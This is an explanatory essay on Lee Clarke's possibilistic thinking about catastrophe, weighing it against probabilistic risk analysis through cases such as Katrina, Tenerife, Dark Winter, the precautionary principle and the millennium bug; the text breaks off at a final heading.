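# Lee Clarke's possibilistic thinking and worst-case reasoning about catastrophe

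## What is possibilistic thinking, and why does Clarke say probabilities mislead about disasters?

Possibilistic thinking is a way of reasoning about danger that starts from what could happen and how bad it would be, without ignoring how likely it is. The term in this sense is Lee Clarke's. Clarke is a sociologist of disaster and professor emeritus at Rutgers University who has studied civil defence, evacuation, panic and the failures of organisations. He argued for possibilistic thinking at length in the book *Worst Cases* (2005, often cited as 2006) and more briefly in *Possibilistic Thinking* (2008), a paper in the journal *Social Research*.

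Clarke contrasts possibilistic thinking with probabilistic thinking, which means judging a danger by how likely it is, usually together with how bad it would be. When Howard (2005) asked him about the difference in *Disaster Could Have Been Far Worse, Says Sociologist*, Clarke described people who ask what the chances are and see little need to worry if they are very low. Possibilistic thinkers accept that the chances are low but also ask what would happen if the disaster occurred. In *Worst Case Katrina* (2005), an essay for the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), Clarke gives the example of a nuclear power plant. He considers a meltdown highly unlikely but still thinks it is worth asking what happens if the plant "has a particularly bad day".

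Clarke argues against probabilism, the view that only reasoning from probabilities is rational. He told the University of Chicago Press, in *An Interview with Lee Clarke*, that this view had taken hold over the past couple of hundred years. He sometimes also uses "probabilism" to mean ordinary probabilistic thinking. He uses "worst case" to mean an event, past or imagined, that people judge to be about as bad as its kind can get. That judgement is partly cultural, so it doesn't depend only on the number of deaths.

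### The argument against probabilism

Clarke begins by arguing, in *Possibilistic thinking*, that large disasters have no meaningful statistical distribution like that of human heights. Heights follow a normal curve, so anyone who knows the average and the spread knows roughly how tall the next person will be. In an extract from his book, quoted in the blog post *Probability/Possibility* (2005), he says more bluntly that there are no "average events" among actual disasters.

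Clarke adds that almost any big event one can name in advance is unlikely, so the future will look safe to someone who considers the dangers one at a time. As an invented example, suppose a country faces a hundred independent disasters, each with a 1 per cent chance of striking in a given year. The chance that at least one strikes that year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Clarke likes to quote the political scientist Scott Sagan, who wrote that "things that have never happened before happen all the time". The calculation is ordinary probability theory, though, so the mistake lies in looking only at the individual risks.

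Past frequencies are also a doubtful guide because the world that produced them has changed. Clarke thinks modern societies make larger disasters possible through concentration and interdependence. He told the University of Chicago Press that people work in tall buildings, put houses in canyons that naturally burn and build cities on coasts where storm surges are normal. Some dangers are new, such as a disaster at a cooling pool for spent nuclear fuel, which nobody could have suffered sixty years earlier. He told Howard that one rail car of chlorine near Los Angeles puts four million people at risk. If exposure keeps growing, even a perfect record of past losses will understate future losses.

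Clarke concludes that consequences need attention of their own, whatever the odds. His main case is Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in August 2005, just before his book appeared. His SSRC essay quotes Lieutenant General Carl Strock, commander of the US Army Corps of Engineers, who said that flood projects had prepared the city for a probable scenario and not for the worst one. Strock said the Corps had a 99.5 per cent assurance that this would be all right. Clarke blames a failure of imagination, but his own essay complicates that diagnosis. Thirteen months before Katrina, emergency officials had run a simulation, Hurricane Pam, in which the storm surge topped the levees and more than a million people evacuated. The officials had therefore pictured the flood, but by Clarke's account they did not firmly expect it to happen.

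Clarke also makes a political argument. In the extract that *Probability/Possibility* quotes, he says that governments and institutions nearly always have an interest in offering the public reassuring probabilities. This claim is about motive, so it could be true even if every statistical step above were wrong.

Clarke uses everyday examples to show that possibilistic thinking is already common and sensible. Air passengers board because they know that a crash is extremely unlikely, but they also know what happens if the aircraft gets into serious trouble at thirty thousand feet. Clarke thinks it reasonable to worry about both the likelihood and the consequences. His other example is life insurance. People who buy it are in effect betting the insurer that they will die today. They will almost certainly lose that bet, yet people who don't buy life insurance are called irresponsible.

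Clarke does not reject probability. He told Howard that he wanted "a balance", and in the SSRC essay he accepts that forecasters should go on assigning probabilities to the paths a hurricane might take. He also acknowledges that a possibilistic planner would have evacuated New Orleans on the Thursday before Katrina, and that the evacuation might have proved unnecessary if the storm had turned back towards Tampa. It is hard to see how a mayor could weigh that risk without asking how likely the turn was.

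### How much of this probability theory already covers

The complaint about the normal curve is correct, but probability theory also covers other distributions. Many quantities follow heavy-tailed distributions, in which very large values are rare but not practically impossible. The best-known kind is the power law, where the frequency of events of size *x* is proportional to *x*^(−α) for some positive constant α. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* makes Clarke's point about averages by noting that the mean of a power law does not represent the whole distribution and that events far above it are relatively common.

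Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events*, estimated how likely an attack as large as one of Clarke's own examples was. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, almost six times as many as the next largest terrorist event. Clauset and Woodard removed 9/11 from a database of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. They then repeatedly drew a random sample from the remaining events, fitted a curve to only the largest events in that sample, and used the curve to estimate the chance of at least one attack as deadly as 9/11. Finally, they averaged the results. For attacks that killed ten people or more, a power law with α of about 2.4 fitted well, which means that attacks at least ten times as deadly are only about 25 times as rare.

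Clauset and Woodard estimated the chance of at least one such attack over the period at between 11 and 35 per cent. They got a similar answer using only the record up to 1998, so an analyst with the right curve could have said three years beforehand that an attack on this scale was well within the range of what terrorism produces. The threefold spread is also a reason for caution. Clauset and Woodard could not tell from the data whether a power law or one of two rival curves fit best, and they stress that choosing the wrong curve for the tail can lead to severe underestimates.

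Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts since the year 1, each with more than 3,000 casualties, and found a tail so heavy that the average seemed at first to be infinite. If it were, the sample average would never settle, because a larger war would eventually raise it again. But the true average must be finite, since no war can kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb therefore transformed the bounded scale of casualties into an unbounded one, fitted the tail on that scale and converted the result back. Their estimate of the average was at least one and a half times the figure calculated directly from the record. Clarke is therefore right that the observed average misleads, but estimating by how much required probability theory.

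Clarke seems to have come round to arguing in these terms. In *Disaster Risk Analysis Part 1*, Etkin, Mamuji and Clarke (2018) examined several types of disaster, found fat tails in all of them, and concluded that analysts who leave out worst cases seriously underestimate total risk. In the sequel, *Disaster Risk Analysis Part 2*, Mamuji and Etkin (2019) reviewed the hazard plans of all fifty US states and thirteen Canadian provinces and territories, along with nine national risk registers. Many used poor equations for risk or methods too coarse to register rare events, and the errors tended to understate risk. The practice Clarke attacks is therefore widespread. It is also bad practice by the standards of probability theory, and some of its fiercest critics work in that field. Mandelbrot and Taleb, for example, attack reliance on the bell curve in finance in *A focus on the exceptions that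 prove the rule*.

On the subjective reading, a probability is a degree of belief, so a person can hold one about something that has never happened and revise it as evidence comes in. Someone with this view will take "disasters have no meaningful distribution" as a reason for wide uncertainty, and will still use probabilities to express that uncertainty.

The strongest objection to Clarke's everyday examples is that expected value already includes consequences, since it is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a life insurance policy costs $400 a year and pays $300,000 if the holder dies, and that the chance of death in the year is one in 1,000. The expected payout is $300, so in dollars alone the policy is a poor bet. But a family that has lost its main income needs money far more than it needed the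 $400. If the payout would do the family more than a thousand times the good that the premium would have done, buying the policy has the higher expected value, and no new kind of reasoning is needed to justify it. Moreover, insurers can sell such policies because they know death rates very well, which makes life insurance an odd model for dangers that supposedly have no usable probability distribution.

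The example of flying is not much stronger. A crash has the same consequences on an airline that loses one flight in ten million as on one that loses one in ten, but people would board only the first because a crash is much less likely.

Mamuji and Etkin offer a better example for Clarke's argument. They imagine a community with two risks. One costs it 1 per cent of its assets every year, and the other has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a loss a hundred times as large. The expected annual losses are equal, but the community can live with the yearly loss indefinitely and may never recover from the rare one. An analyst who counts only dollars will wrongly rank the two as equal. The usual fix is to give ruin a value worse than its dollar cost. The philosopher Lara Buchak goes further. According to Sean Carroll's summary of her view on Preposterous Universe, a person can rationally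 be averse to the worst outcome over and above the values and probabilities involved. Both approaches still take the probabilities into account.

Clarke's criticism therefore applies to planners who dismiss a danger once its probability falls below some threshold, but not to those who multiply that probability by the size of the loss.

### When the estimate itself may be wrong

That defence of expected value depends on having a trustworthy probability to multiply by. For catastrophes the loss is enormous and the probability tiny, and if the probability is wrong by a factor of a thousand, the expected loss is too. Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) question whether probabilities can properly reflect what analysts know about such rare events, and they review alternatives including ranges of probability and formal "possibilistic measures". Climate science has a similar dispute, in which Katzav,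 in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, argues for statements about what is possible and against a recent defence of probabilities. The "possibilistic" methods in these papers are technical ways of representing uncertainty, and someone could accept Clarke's advice to planners without adopting any of them.

The clearest account of how a small number can mislead comes from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*. They start from a report that puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound, and the argument may contain a mistake. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument. Then:

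P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The report gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, which it puts at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The case where the argument is sound then contributes just under one in a billion to the total probability, and the case where it is flawed contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The correction hardly matters for larger risks. A published figure of 10 per cent would remain almost exactly 10 per cent.

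One in 1,000 is a plausible estimate of the chance of a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite research on biomedical papers which estimated that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if every paper received the scrutiny that those in top journals get. Physicists also make serious mistakes. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

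The other invented number, the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, is much harder to defend. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what value to give it in the case they care about most, the safety of particle colliders. They describe an influential analysis that used about thirty steps of reasoning to put the risk of one American collider creating a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw. Part of the case for safety was that the Earth had survived natural collisions of the same kind, but observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. When Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument, the bound on the risk fell to under one in a trillion per year. A flaw in a safety argument is therefore a reason to re-examine the risk, which may turn out to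 have been small all along.

Ord and colleagues point out that doubt about an argument that puts a risk at one in a billion will raise the estimate far more readily than lower it, because almost any other value would be higher. They add that this doubt can shrink if several independent arguments support the conclusion that something is safe, since all of them would have to fail before the reassurance is lost.

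This result justifies Clarke's suspicion of tiny, comforting numbers, for a more precise reason than any he gives. But the correction uses only the rules of probability, so it doesn't support the idea that rational people need some other way of reasoning. Those rules can correct the numbers only up to a point, because the formula needs a value for P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the argument is wrong, and gives no way to find it. Even a rough estimate requires asking how the argument might fail and what would happen next, which is much closer to what Clarke recommends than to calculation.

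New Orleans fits this reading better than it fits Clarke's own. As Mamuji and Etkin note, the levees failed in a Category 3 hurricane, which they were supposedly built to withstand. Clarke treats the 99.5 per cent assurance as a bet on the weather that the Corps happened to lose, but an assurance based on the odds of a larger storm holds only if the levees work. To find the weakness, someone had to imagine the levees failing in a storm they were supposed to withstand. Neither better storm statistics nor imagining a bigger storm would have exposed it.

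Telling people to think about what is possible may not be enough to produce that kind of imagination. Derbyshire (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, reports an experiment on the wording of scenario exercises. Participants took "plausible" to mean much the same as "probable", and they gave more extreme values when asked for surprising outcomes instead.

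## How can a planner tell a useful worst case from an idle one?

People can imagine far more disasters than anyone could prepare for, so a planner who takes Clarke's advice needs a way to discard scenarios. Clarke looks for one in counterfactuals, which describe how events would have gone had something been different. He explains how to tell a good "what if" from a bad one in the third chapter of *Worst Cases*, and he proposes tools to discipline the approach in *Possibilistic thinking*.

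In *The Rise of the Futurists*, a Brookings Institution paper, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) summarise two tests from Clarke's 2008 paper. Under the minimal-rewrite test, a counterfactual should change as little of history as possible. Under the capability test, it should describe a world people could have reached with the capabilities they actually had.

Montgomery and Nelson adapt both tests to scenarios about the future, mainly those involving military uses of AI. A scenario should not depend on a sudden break in technological trends, or on organisations that adopt new tools quickly and perfectly. They add that it must contain a new idea with lessons that apply beyond the scenario itself. Without that requirement, the safest way to pass would be to describe a future much like the present.

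### The small causes of Tenerife

On 27 March 1977 two Boeing 747s, one belonging to KLM and the other to Pan Am, collided in fog at Los Rodeos airport on Tenerife. Casti, Jones and Pennock (2016), in *Lessons From the Biggest Air Disaster*, report 583 deaths and 61 survivors, and blame a chain of human and communication errors. A bomb had closed the airport on Gran Canaria, so flights bound for it landed at Tenerife instead and filled a usually quiet airport. *The worst accident* describes Los Rodeos as having only one runway and standing next to a mountain where fog could form quickly. The KLM captain began his take-off without clearance while the Pan Am aircraft was still on the runway.

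In *Worst Case Disasters of the Past*, Clarke estimates that maybe a dozen things had to go wrong, and that the aircraft would not have collided if any one of them had gone right. He calls this the "small causes problem". Many of the changes that would have saved the passengers easily pass the minimal-rewrite test. For instance, if the fog had come half an hour later, the two crews would probably have seen each other.

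In hindsight, it is therefore easy to see how the Tenerife disaster could have been avoided, but it would have been almost impossible to predict in detail. To use invented numbers, if a disaster needs twelve independent conditions and each holds on one day in ten, all twelve will coincide on one day in a trillion. Nobody in 1976 could have justified preparing for the exact sequence at Tenerife. But many other sequences also end with two aircraft on one runway in fog, and the chance of a collision is the chance that any of them occurs.

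A forward-looking scenario should specify the outcome but leave open how it comes about, so that planners can look for defences that work against many possible causes. Ground radar, for example, shows a controller that a runway is occupied, whatever mistakes put the aircraft there. Extra detail also makes a story more persuasive than it should be. Montgomery and Nelson warn about the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a scenario more likely as more events are added to it, although the probability of A and B can never exceed the probability of A alone.

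Small causes can also turn a near miss into a catastrophe. In July 2001 a freight train caught fire in a tunnel in Baltimore, and Clarke asks what would have happened if it had been carrying high-level nuclear waste. By his account, even the most conservative estimates had the fire burning at 1,500 degrees Fahrenheit for 24 hours, while the federal rule required waste containers to withstand 1,475 degrees for thirty minutes. His question changes only the cargo, and it is useful because engineers can check how long a container would last in such a fire.

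Clarke's own scenarios are less disciplined. In *Worst Case Disasters of the Future*, Clarke describes a hurricane that stalls over the Turkey Point nuclear power station in Florida and destroys its cooling pools. Both containment shells then fail because of a weakness nobody had noticed, and the storm loops back to wreck Miami Beach. The storm's return makes the story less probable without helping a planner understand the reactors. The core of the scenario is sound, though. Clarke's fictional planners ask who would have thought that a natural and a technological disaster could happen together, and in 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan.

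In another scenario, the whole United States has no electricity for three months. By the end of that time the government has moved to Europe, and two-thirds of the population eventually die. This is hard to reconcile with the capability test, because utilities, the armed forces and foreign governments would have to achieve almost nothing in those three months.

The tests give a planner little help in deciding how large an imagined disaster should be. In Clarke's Chicago scenario, three ruptured chlorine cars kill 2 million people, while in the publisher's description of Clarke's book, a single car kills 7 million near Los Angeles.

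### Dark Winter

Montgomery and Nelson credit Clarke's paper for the lessons they draw from Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack on the United States. They consider the exercise a good example of a largely fictional scenario that taught general lessons.

Four organisations, among them the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense Studies, held the Dark Winter exercise at Andrews Air Force Base on 22 and 23 June 2001. Former senior officials played members of the National Security Council, with the former senator Sam Nunn as president, and met three times over two simulated weeks. In *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"*, O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby (2002) report that the organisers worked the players' decisions into the story where they could.

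The players soon faced a vaccine shortage. The first cases appeared in Oklahoma, and Frank Keating, the state's real governor at the time, wanted all 3.5 million residents vaccinated within 72 hours. According to the magazine Pitt Med, there were 12 million doses for a nation of 280 million. Keating was asking for 29 per cent of the vaccine for just over 1 per cent of the population. By the end of the exercise, the vaccine had run out and smallpox had spread to 25 states and 15 other countries.

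In the Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*, the organisers report a complete lack of surge capacity. Hospitals had no reserve of staff or beds for a sudden rush of patients, and vaccine manufacturers could not quickly increase production. The organisers also found "fault lines" between federal, state and local government. In *Unprepared*, a book on global health emergencies, Lakoff describes a quarrel that broke out as states began to seal their borders. One player urged the president, played by Nunn, to take control of the National Guard. A governor objected that this was a matter for the states, and the president feared "absolute chaos" if the two levels of government fought each other.

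Lakoff also shows how much of the result the designers had settled beforehand. They studied 34 European smallpox outbreaks from 1958 to 1973 and took their transmission rate from the 1972 outbreak in Yugoslavia. They chose that rate because it would produce a cascading crisis, not because it was the most likely. No decision available to the players could have averted disaster. Specialists had identified the main weaknesses in advance, and the designers built the exercise to draw attention to them.

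The simulated death toll depends on invented numbers, so it is not evidence of how a real attack would go. But the vaccine shortage was real, and the organisers' account estimates that new production would have taken at least two to three years. Doubt about who commands the National Guard could also cause trouble in a much milder outbreak. A planner can trust these lessons because they would hold even if the invented numbers were different.

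### Why institutions don't act on good scenarios

The simulated Hurricane Pam of 2004 easily passes both tests because it required only a strong storm and existing agencies. According to Clarke's SSRC essay, the storm had winds of 120 miles an hour and up to 20 inches of rain. Participants drew up plans for search and rescue, medical care and shelter, and a regional director of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) announced "great progress".

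When Katrina approached the following year, nobody provided buses or free trains for residents without cars. Clarke argues that officials could have found out roughly how many there were and who they were. Large evacuations were also possible, since more than 2.5 million people had left Florida's coasts ahead of Hurricane Frances in September 2004. Michael Chertoff, the secretary of homeland security, nevertheless said that the disaster had "exceeded anybody's foresight".

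Clarke writes that preventing the disaster in New Orleans required someone with a clear and expansive imagination, enough power to direct resources, and enough decisiveness to put people before the interests of bureaucracies. Only the first requirement concerns scenarios. Better tests for worst cases would have done little for New Orleans, because its officials already had a useful worst case.

In an earlier book, *Mission Improbable*, Clarke uses the term "fantasy documents" for plans that promise control nobody has. His examples include a Post Office plan to deliver mail after a nuclear war, oil companies' promises to collect 10 million gallons spilled at sea, and a plan to evacuate congested Long Island after a nuclear accident. Nobody had experience doing these things, so the planners told stories that made the experience they did have look relevant. Clarke thinks such plans serve to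 persuade the public that dangerous systems are safe and that experts are in charge. A planner can apply the capability test to the promised response as well as to the imagined disaster.

*Probability/Possibility* quotes an extract in which Clarke says that decision-makers "often have an interest in not learning" from their mistakes. He adds that counterfactuals help show how power and interest shape what people may legitimately worry about. The loss of the USS *Indianapolis* in July 1945 is a good example. The cruiser's captain, Charles McVay, asked for an escort, but a vice admiral decided that the ship didn't need one. McVay later stopped zigzagging when the sky clouded over, and a Japanese submarine sank the ship when the clouds briefly parted. Only 316 of the 1,196 men aboard survived.

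Asking "What if McVay had kept zigzagging?" puts the blame on the captain, and asking "What if the navy had sent an escort?" puts it on his superiors. Both changes are small and were within the navy's power, so the tests give no reason to choose one question over the other. The navy blamed McVay, whom Clarke regards as a scapegoat.

Institutions sometimes prefer alarm to reassurance, though. Dark Winter's organisers wanted to alarm senior officials into acting on biological weapons. In *Terrible Ifs* (2008), an article on US defence policy, Friedman argues that defence officials and politicians regularly use worst-case dangers to justify spending. Clarke is persuasive that institutions are tempted to hide scenarios that would embarrass them, but a planner also needs to watch for the temptation to promote scenarios that would increase their budgets.

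### Preparing for organisations to fail

Clarke's remedy is to assume that large organisations will fail and to prepare the people who will be present when disaster strikes. He told the University of Chicago Press that resources should move "down to the very local level", because people die where they live and work. In a plane crash, the real first responder is the passenger in the next seat. Schoolteachers become part of the critical infrastructure if a toxic cloud drifts towards a city, and undertakers do in a severe flu epidemic. Clarke calls this "disorganizing for disaster", meaning relying on networks and community preparation instead of central command.

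Clarke wants governments to stay involved. He told Howard that large organisations have to take part because the tasks are overwhelming. He also said, though, that bureaucracies exist to handle normal conditions and cope badly with extreme ones.

Local preparation makes most sense in the first minutes or hours, before outside help can arrive. It helps less with a shortage like the one in Dark Winter. Teachers and neighbours cannot make smallpox vaccine, and someone still has to divide 12 million doses among the states, even if each state looks after its own residents first. In the exercise, distribution varied from state to state and was often chaotic. A planner who expects central government to fail at this task needs to improve central as well as local preparation.

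### What counts as worst, and how much to spend on it

In his review *What, Me Worry?* (Christianity Today, 2006), John Wilson complains that Clarke's "worst cases" can mean anything from the explosion of the airship *Hindenburg* to human extinction, and that "a notion so elastic has little purchase."

Clarke accepts that "worst case" is a broad category. He told the University of Chicago Press that what people call a worst case is "ultimately a matter of culture", and that anyone who ranks disasters must first choose a benchmark. His own list of past worst cases includes the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which killed nobody but turned the American public against nuclear power, and the 1992 crash of an El Al cargo plane near Amsterdam, which he lists "because it is so bizarre".

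This is a reasonable account of how people come to remember some disasters and forget others, but it is of little help to a planner. An agency that prepares for the most shocking event will make different choices from one that prepares for the most deaths or for the losses that take longest to repair. Wilson's complaint therefore applies to any plan that invokes "the worst case" without giving a benchmark. Clarke also often says that worst cases can always be worse, so a planner has no natural point at which to stop adding damage to the scenario.

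Even with a benchmark, the two tests only screen scenarios. Paul Laity, reviewing Clarke in the London Review of Books' *Short Cuts* (2005), asked how many other priorities people should shelve to prepare for the worst. He cited Clarke's suggestion that we think of nursing homes as "excellent terrorist targets". A scenario in which terrorists attack a nursing home changes little about the world and needs no new weapon, so it passes both tests. So does an attack on almost any other building, and guarding them all would be far too expensive.

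The minimal-rewrite test doesn't favour likely events either, as Tenerife shows: a small change would have undone a sequence that was itself extraordinarily unlikely.

Planners can also give too much attention to a scenario that is possible. Montgomery and Nelson cite Nancy Kanwisher's finding that 90 per cent of the nuclear war scenarios at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, assumed a surprise attack on the United States in 1960, although such an attack was highly unlikely. They add that preparing for surprise attack led to keeping nuclear weapons on hair-trigger alert, which made accidental use more likely.

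Planners need at least a rough probability to decide how much to spend. Friedman gives the simplest case, in which a 1 per cent chance of a $10,000 loss justifies paying up to $100 to prevent it. A one-in-a-million chance of the same loss would justify paying one cent. A ruinous loss can justify paying more than the expected loss, as with life insurance. Clarke acknowledged to Howard that acting on possibilities "is going to cost us", but his tests don't help a planner work out when the cost is too high.

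## Does possibilistic thinking lead to the precautionary principle, and does it justify too much?

The precautionary principle is a family of principles which hold that a lack of proof of harm is no reason to delay protection against serious or irreversible damage. It emerged in the 1970s and 1980s in policy on marine pollution and hazardous chemicals. Clarke's tests for scenarios lack a way to decide how much protection is worth paying for. The precautionary principle is a natural place to look for one, since Clarke calls it "quintessentially worst case thinking".

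Versions of the precautionary principle differ a great deal, as Vlek (2009) shows by comparing several in *A Precautionary-Principled Approach Towards Uncertain Risks*. The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992. Under it, lack of "full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This removes one excuse for inaction, but someone still has to work out which measures are cost-effective.

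Under a strong version of the precautionary principle, nobody may go ahead with a risky activity until they have shown that it is safe. The United Nations' World Charter for Nature of 1982 comes close, since it opposes activities whose potential harms people do not fully understand. The Wingspread Statement of 1998 puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Taken literally, the strong version would stop almost anything new.

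The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It needs no probabilities and, unlike the weak precautionary principle, always yields a decision. Vlek describes it as an indiscriminate belief in bad luck whatever one chooses, and points out that a lack of probabilities is no logical reason to prefer pessimism to optimism.

Clarke commits himself to much less than maximin. Furedi (2009), in *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment*, quotes him as suggesting that the precautionary principle may do most good by pushing officials to look for surprising interactions and unintended effects. Furedi, a sociologist and critic of Clarke, treats this as an explicit endorsement of the principle. But Clarke is recommending what officials should think about, and they could consider all of these interactions and effects and still decide to build, delay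 or ban. The philosopher Katie Steele interprets the principle similarly in *The precautionary principle*, as guidance on setting up a decision to include all the feasible options and possible outcomes, and not as a rival to the standard rules for making one.

### How the choice of scenarios decides the answer

Suppose a planner uses maximin to decide whether a government should build a nuclear power plant. The plant is worth 10 if it runs safely and −1,000 if it melts down, and not building it is worth 0. The planner then adds a scenario in which not building the plant leads to power shortages, an outcome worth −1,200.

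| Option | Best outcome | Worst outcome at first | Worst outcome with shortages included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 10 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Don't build | 0 | 0 | −1,200 |

At first, maximin favours not building, because 0 is better than −1,000. Once the planner includes the shortages, maximin favours building, because −1,000 is better than −1,200, even though neither disaster has become more or less likely. If someone then imagines a meltdown that also poisons a city's water, with a value of −1,500, maximin again favours not building.

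Expected value also depends on which scenarios the planner includes, but very unlikely ones have little effect on it. If the chance of a meltdown is *p*, building is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*, which is positive when *p* is below about 1 per cent. A one-in-a-million chance of the shortages lowers the value of not building by only 0.0012, but under maximin the same chance reverses the decision.

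The security technologist Bruce Schneier makes this complaint with the same example in *Worst-Case Thinking* (2010). A nuclear plant could melt down, but without it the country could run short of power and society could collapse. Worst-case thinking can therefore support any position or its opposite. Schneier also objects that worst-case thinking covers only half of the cost-benefit equation, wrongly requires anyone proposing an action to prove that a nightmare is impossible, and "validates ignorance".

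Schneier criticizes people who imagine the worst outcome and then act "as if it were a certainty", which Clarke does not advise. The complaint about costs and benefits is a fair criticism of maximin. In the first version of the example, maximin would still rule out the plant if it were worth 10,000 instead of 10. Clarke at least admits that precautions cost money.

The objection about proof applies to the strong precautionary principle but not to the weak one. Schneier's position is closer to the strong principle than it looks, because he thinks anyone who proposes a change should have to justify it over the status quo. Someone who wants to build a chemical plant would then have the burden of proof, much as under the Wingspread Statement. The remaining disagreement is about how much proof to demand.

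The degree of ignorance depends on the scenario. For example, when Clarke asked what would have happened if nuclear waste had been in the Baltimore tunnel fire, he relied on a known temperature and a known safety standard.

### Iraq and the one percent doctrine

Furedi objects on cultural as well as logical grounds, arguing that in a fearful society "what can possibly go wrong is equated with what is likely to happen". Clarke can reply that he still considers likelihood and wants forecasters to keep estimating it. But Furedi is describing what happens when officials and the public adopt this way of thinking, which Clarke's intentions don't determine. Derbyshire's finding that people blur "plausible" and "probable" gives Furedi some support.

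Furedi also argues that possibilistic thinking lends authority to ignorance. In February 2002 a reporter asked Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, for evidence that Iraq was supplying terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. Rumsfeld replied that the absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Furedi finds a very similar argument in a Greenpeace paper criticising risk-based regulation.

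The slogan is wrong whenever someone has made a serious search. Suppose officials think there is a 50 per cent chance that a country has hidden weapons, and they send inspectors who would have an 80 per cent chance of finding them if they exist. If the inspectors find nothing, the probability that the country has the weapons falls to about 17 per cent. Officials learn little from a failed search only if it was unlikely to find the weapons even if they existed.

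President George W. Bush argued in October 2002 that America could not wait for "final proof" of the threat from Iraq. Furedi draws on Jessica Stern and Jonathan Wiener, who compared such language with a remark by Margot Wallström, the European Union's environment commissioner, that people who smell smoke don't wait for the house to burn down. Vlek notes that American officials presented the 2003 invasion as a precautionary strategy.

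Preparing for a disaster is very different from striking first. If New Orleans has buses ready and the hurricane turns away, the city has wasted some money. An invasion kills people whether or not the weapons exist. It also has its own worst cases. One worst case, which Schneier mentions, is that invading Iraq might destabilise the Middle East and lead to widespread violence. Advocates of the war dwelt on the worst that could come from waiting and gave far too little weight to the worst that could come from invading. Officials who followed Clarke's advice to think about unintended consequences would have had to consider both.

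That reply shows that Clarke wasn't recommending the war, but preparation can also do harm. As the previous section described, preparing for a surprise nuclear attack led to keeping weapons on hair-trigger alert.

The journalist Ron Suskind gave the name "one percent doctrine" to a rule he attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney. Under this rule, the government should respond to a 1 per cent chance that terrorists were obtaining a nuclear weapon as though it were certain. In the power plant example, a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000 is an expected loss of 10. Someone who treats the meltdown as certain will count the full 1,000, and so could justify spending a hundred times as much to prevent it. The doctrine also fails when both options carry a risk. If invading and not invading each carried a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, officials would have to treat both catastrophes as certain.

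A newsletter essay, *Worst Case Scenario Thinking in a Dangerous World*, links the doctrine to a more careful rule called maxmin expected utility. Under this rule, a planner lists every probability estimate that the evidence cannot exclude, calculates each option's expected value under the estimate least favourable to it, and picks the option with the highest result. The rule handles disagreement about the odds pessimistically, but it does not treat a 1 per cent chance as any larger than 1 per cent.

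No single probability can serve as the threshold for action, because the threshold depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Vlek illustrates this with a suitcase that someone has left on a train between Amsterdam and The Hague. He scores the outcomes from 0 to 100:

| Decision | Suitcase is harmless | Suitcase is a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the trains running | 100 | 0 |
| Stop the trains | 60 | 80 |

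Under maximin, stopping the trains is the better choice, because its worst outcome scores 60 and the worst outcome of running them scores 0. But if the chance of a bomb is 20 per cent, running them has an expected value of 80, against 64 for stopping. On these scores, stopping has the higher expected value only when the chance of a bomb is above one in three.

Most people would find that reckless. The problem is the scores, which make a needless stoppage 40 per cent as bad as letting a bomb go off. Vlek also tries scores of 90 and 95 for stopping the trains, which make the delay matter much less relative to the explosion. The threshold then falls to about 9.5 per cent, so a 20 per cent chance is easily enough to justify stopping. Ordinary expected value can therefore justify great caution, provided that the planner is honest about how bad the disaster would be.

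### The millennium bug

Furedi's other main example is the millennium bug. Many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so experts feared that on 1 January 2000 the programs would behave as if it were 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the problem. The consultancy Gartner predicted that 30 per cent of companies worldwide would suffer a critical software failure, and the Wall Street economist Edward Yardeni warned that the bug could cause a famine in the United States. Furedi concludes that precautionary thinking mainly turned technical problems into apocalyptic threats. He also cites industry insiders who blamed consultants' desire for fees.

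The predicted collapse never came, but this could be because the repairs worked. To find out whether the repairs were needed, Furedi would have to compare organisations that repaired their systems with similar ones that did not, which he does not do. If the two groups did equally well, much of the money spent on repairs was probably wasted.

The Y2K bug is also a weak example of acting on ignorance, because programmers knew exactly what the fault was. They could search for two-digit dates and test a system by setting its clock forward. Furedi's criticism is stronger against the predictions of famine, which depended on many further failures that nobody had shown to be likely. A company could reject those predictions and still have good reason to fix its payroll software.

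### Probability neglect

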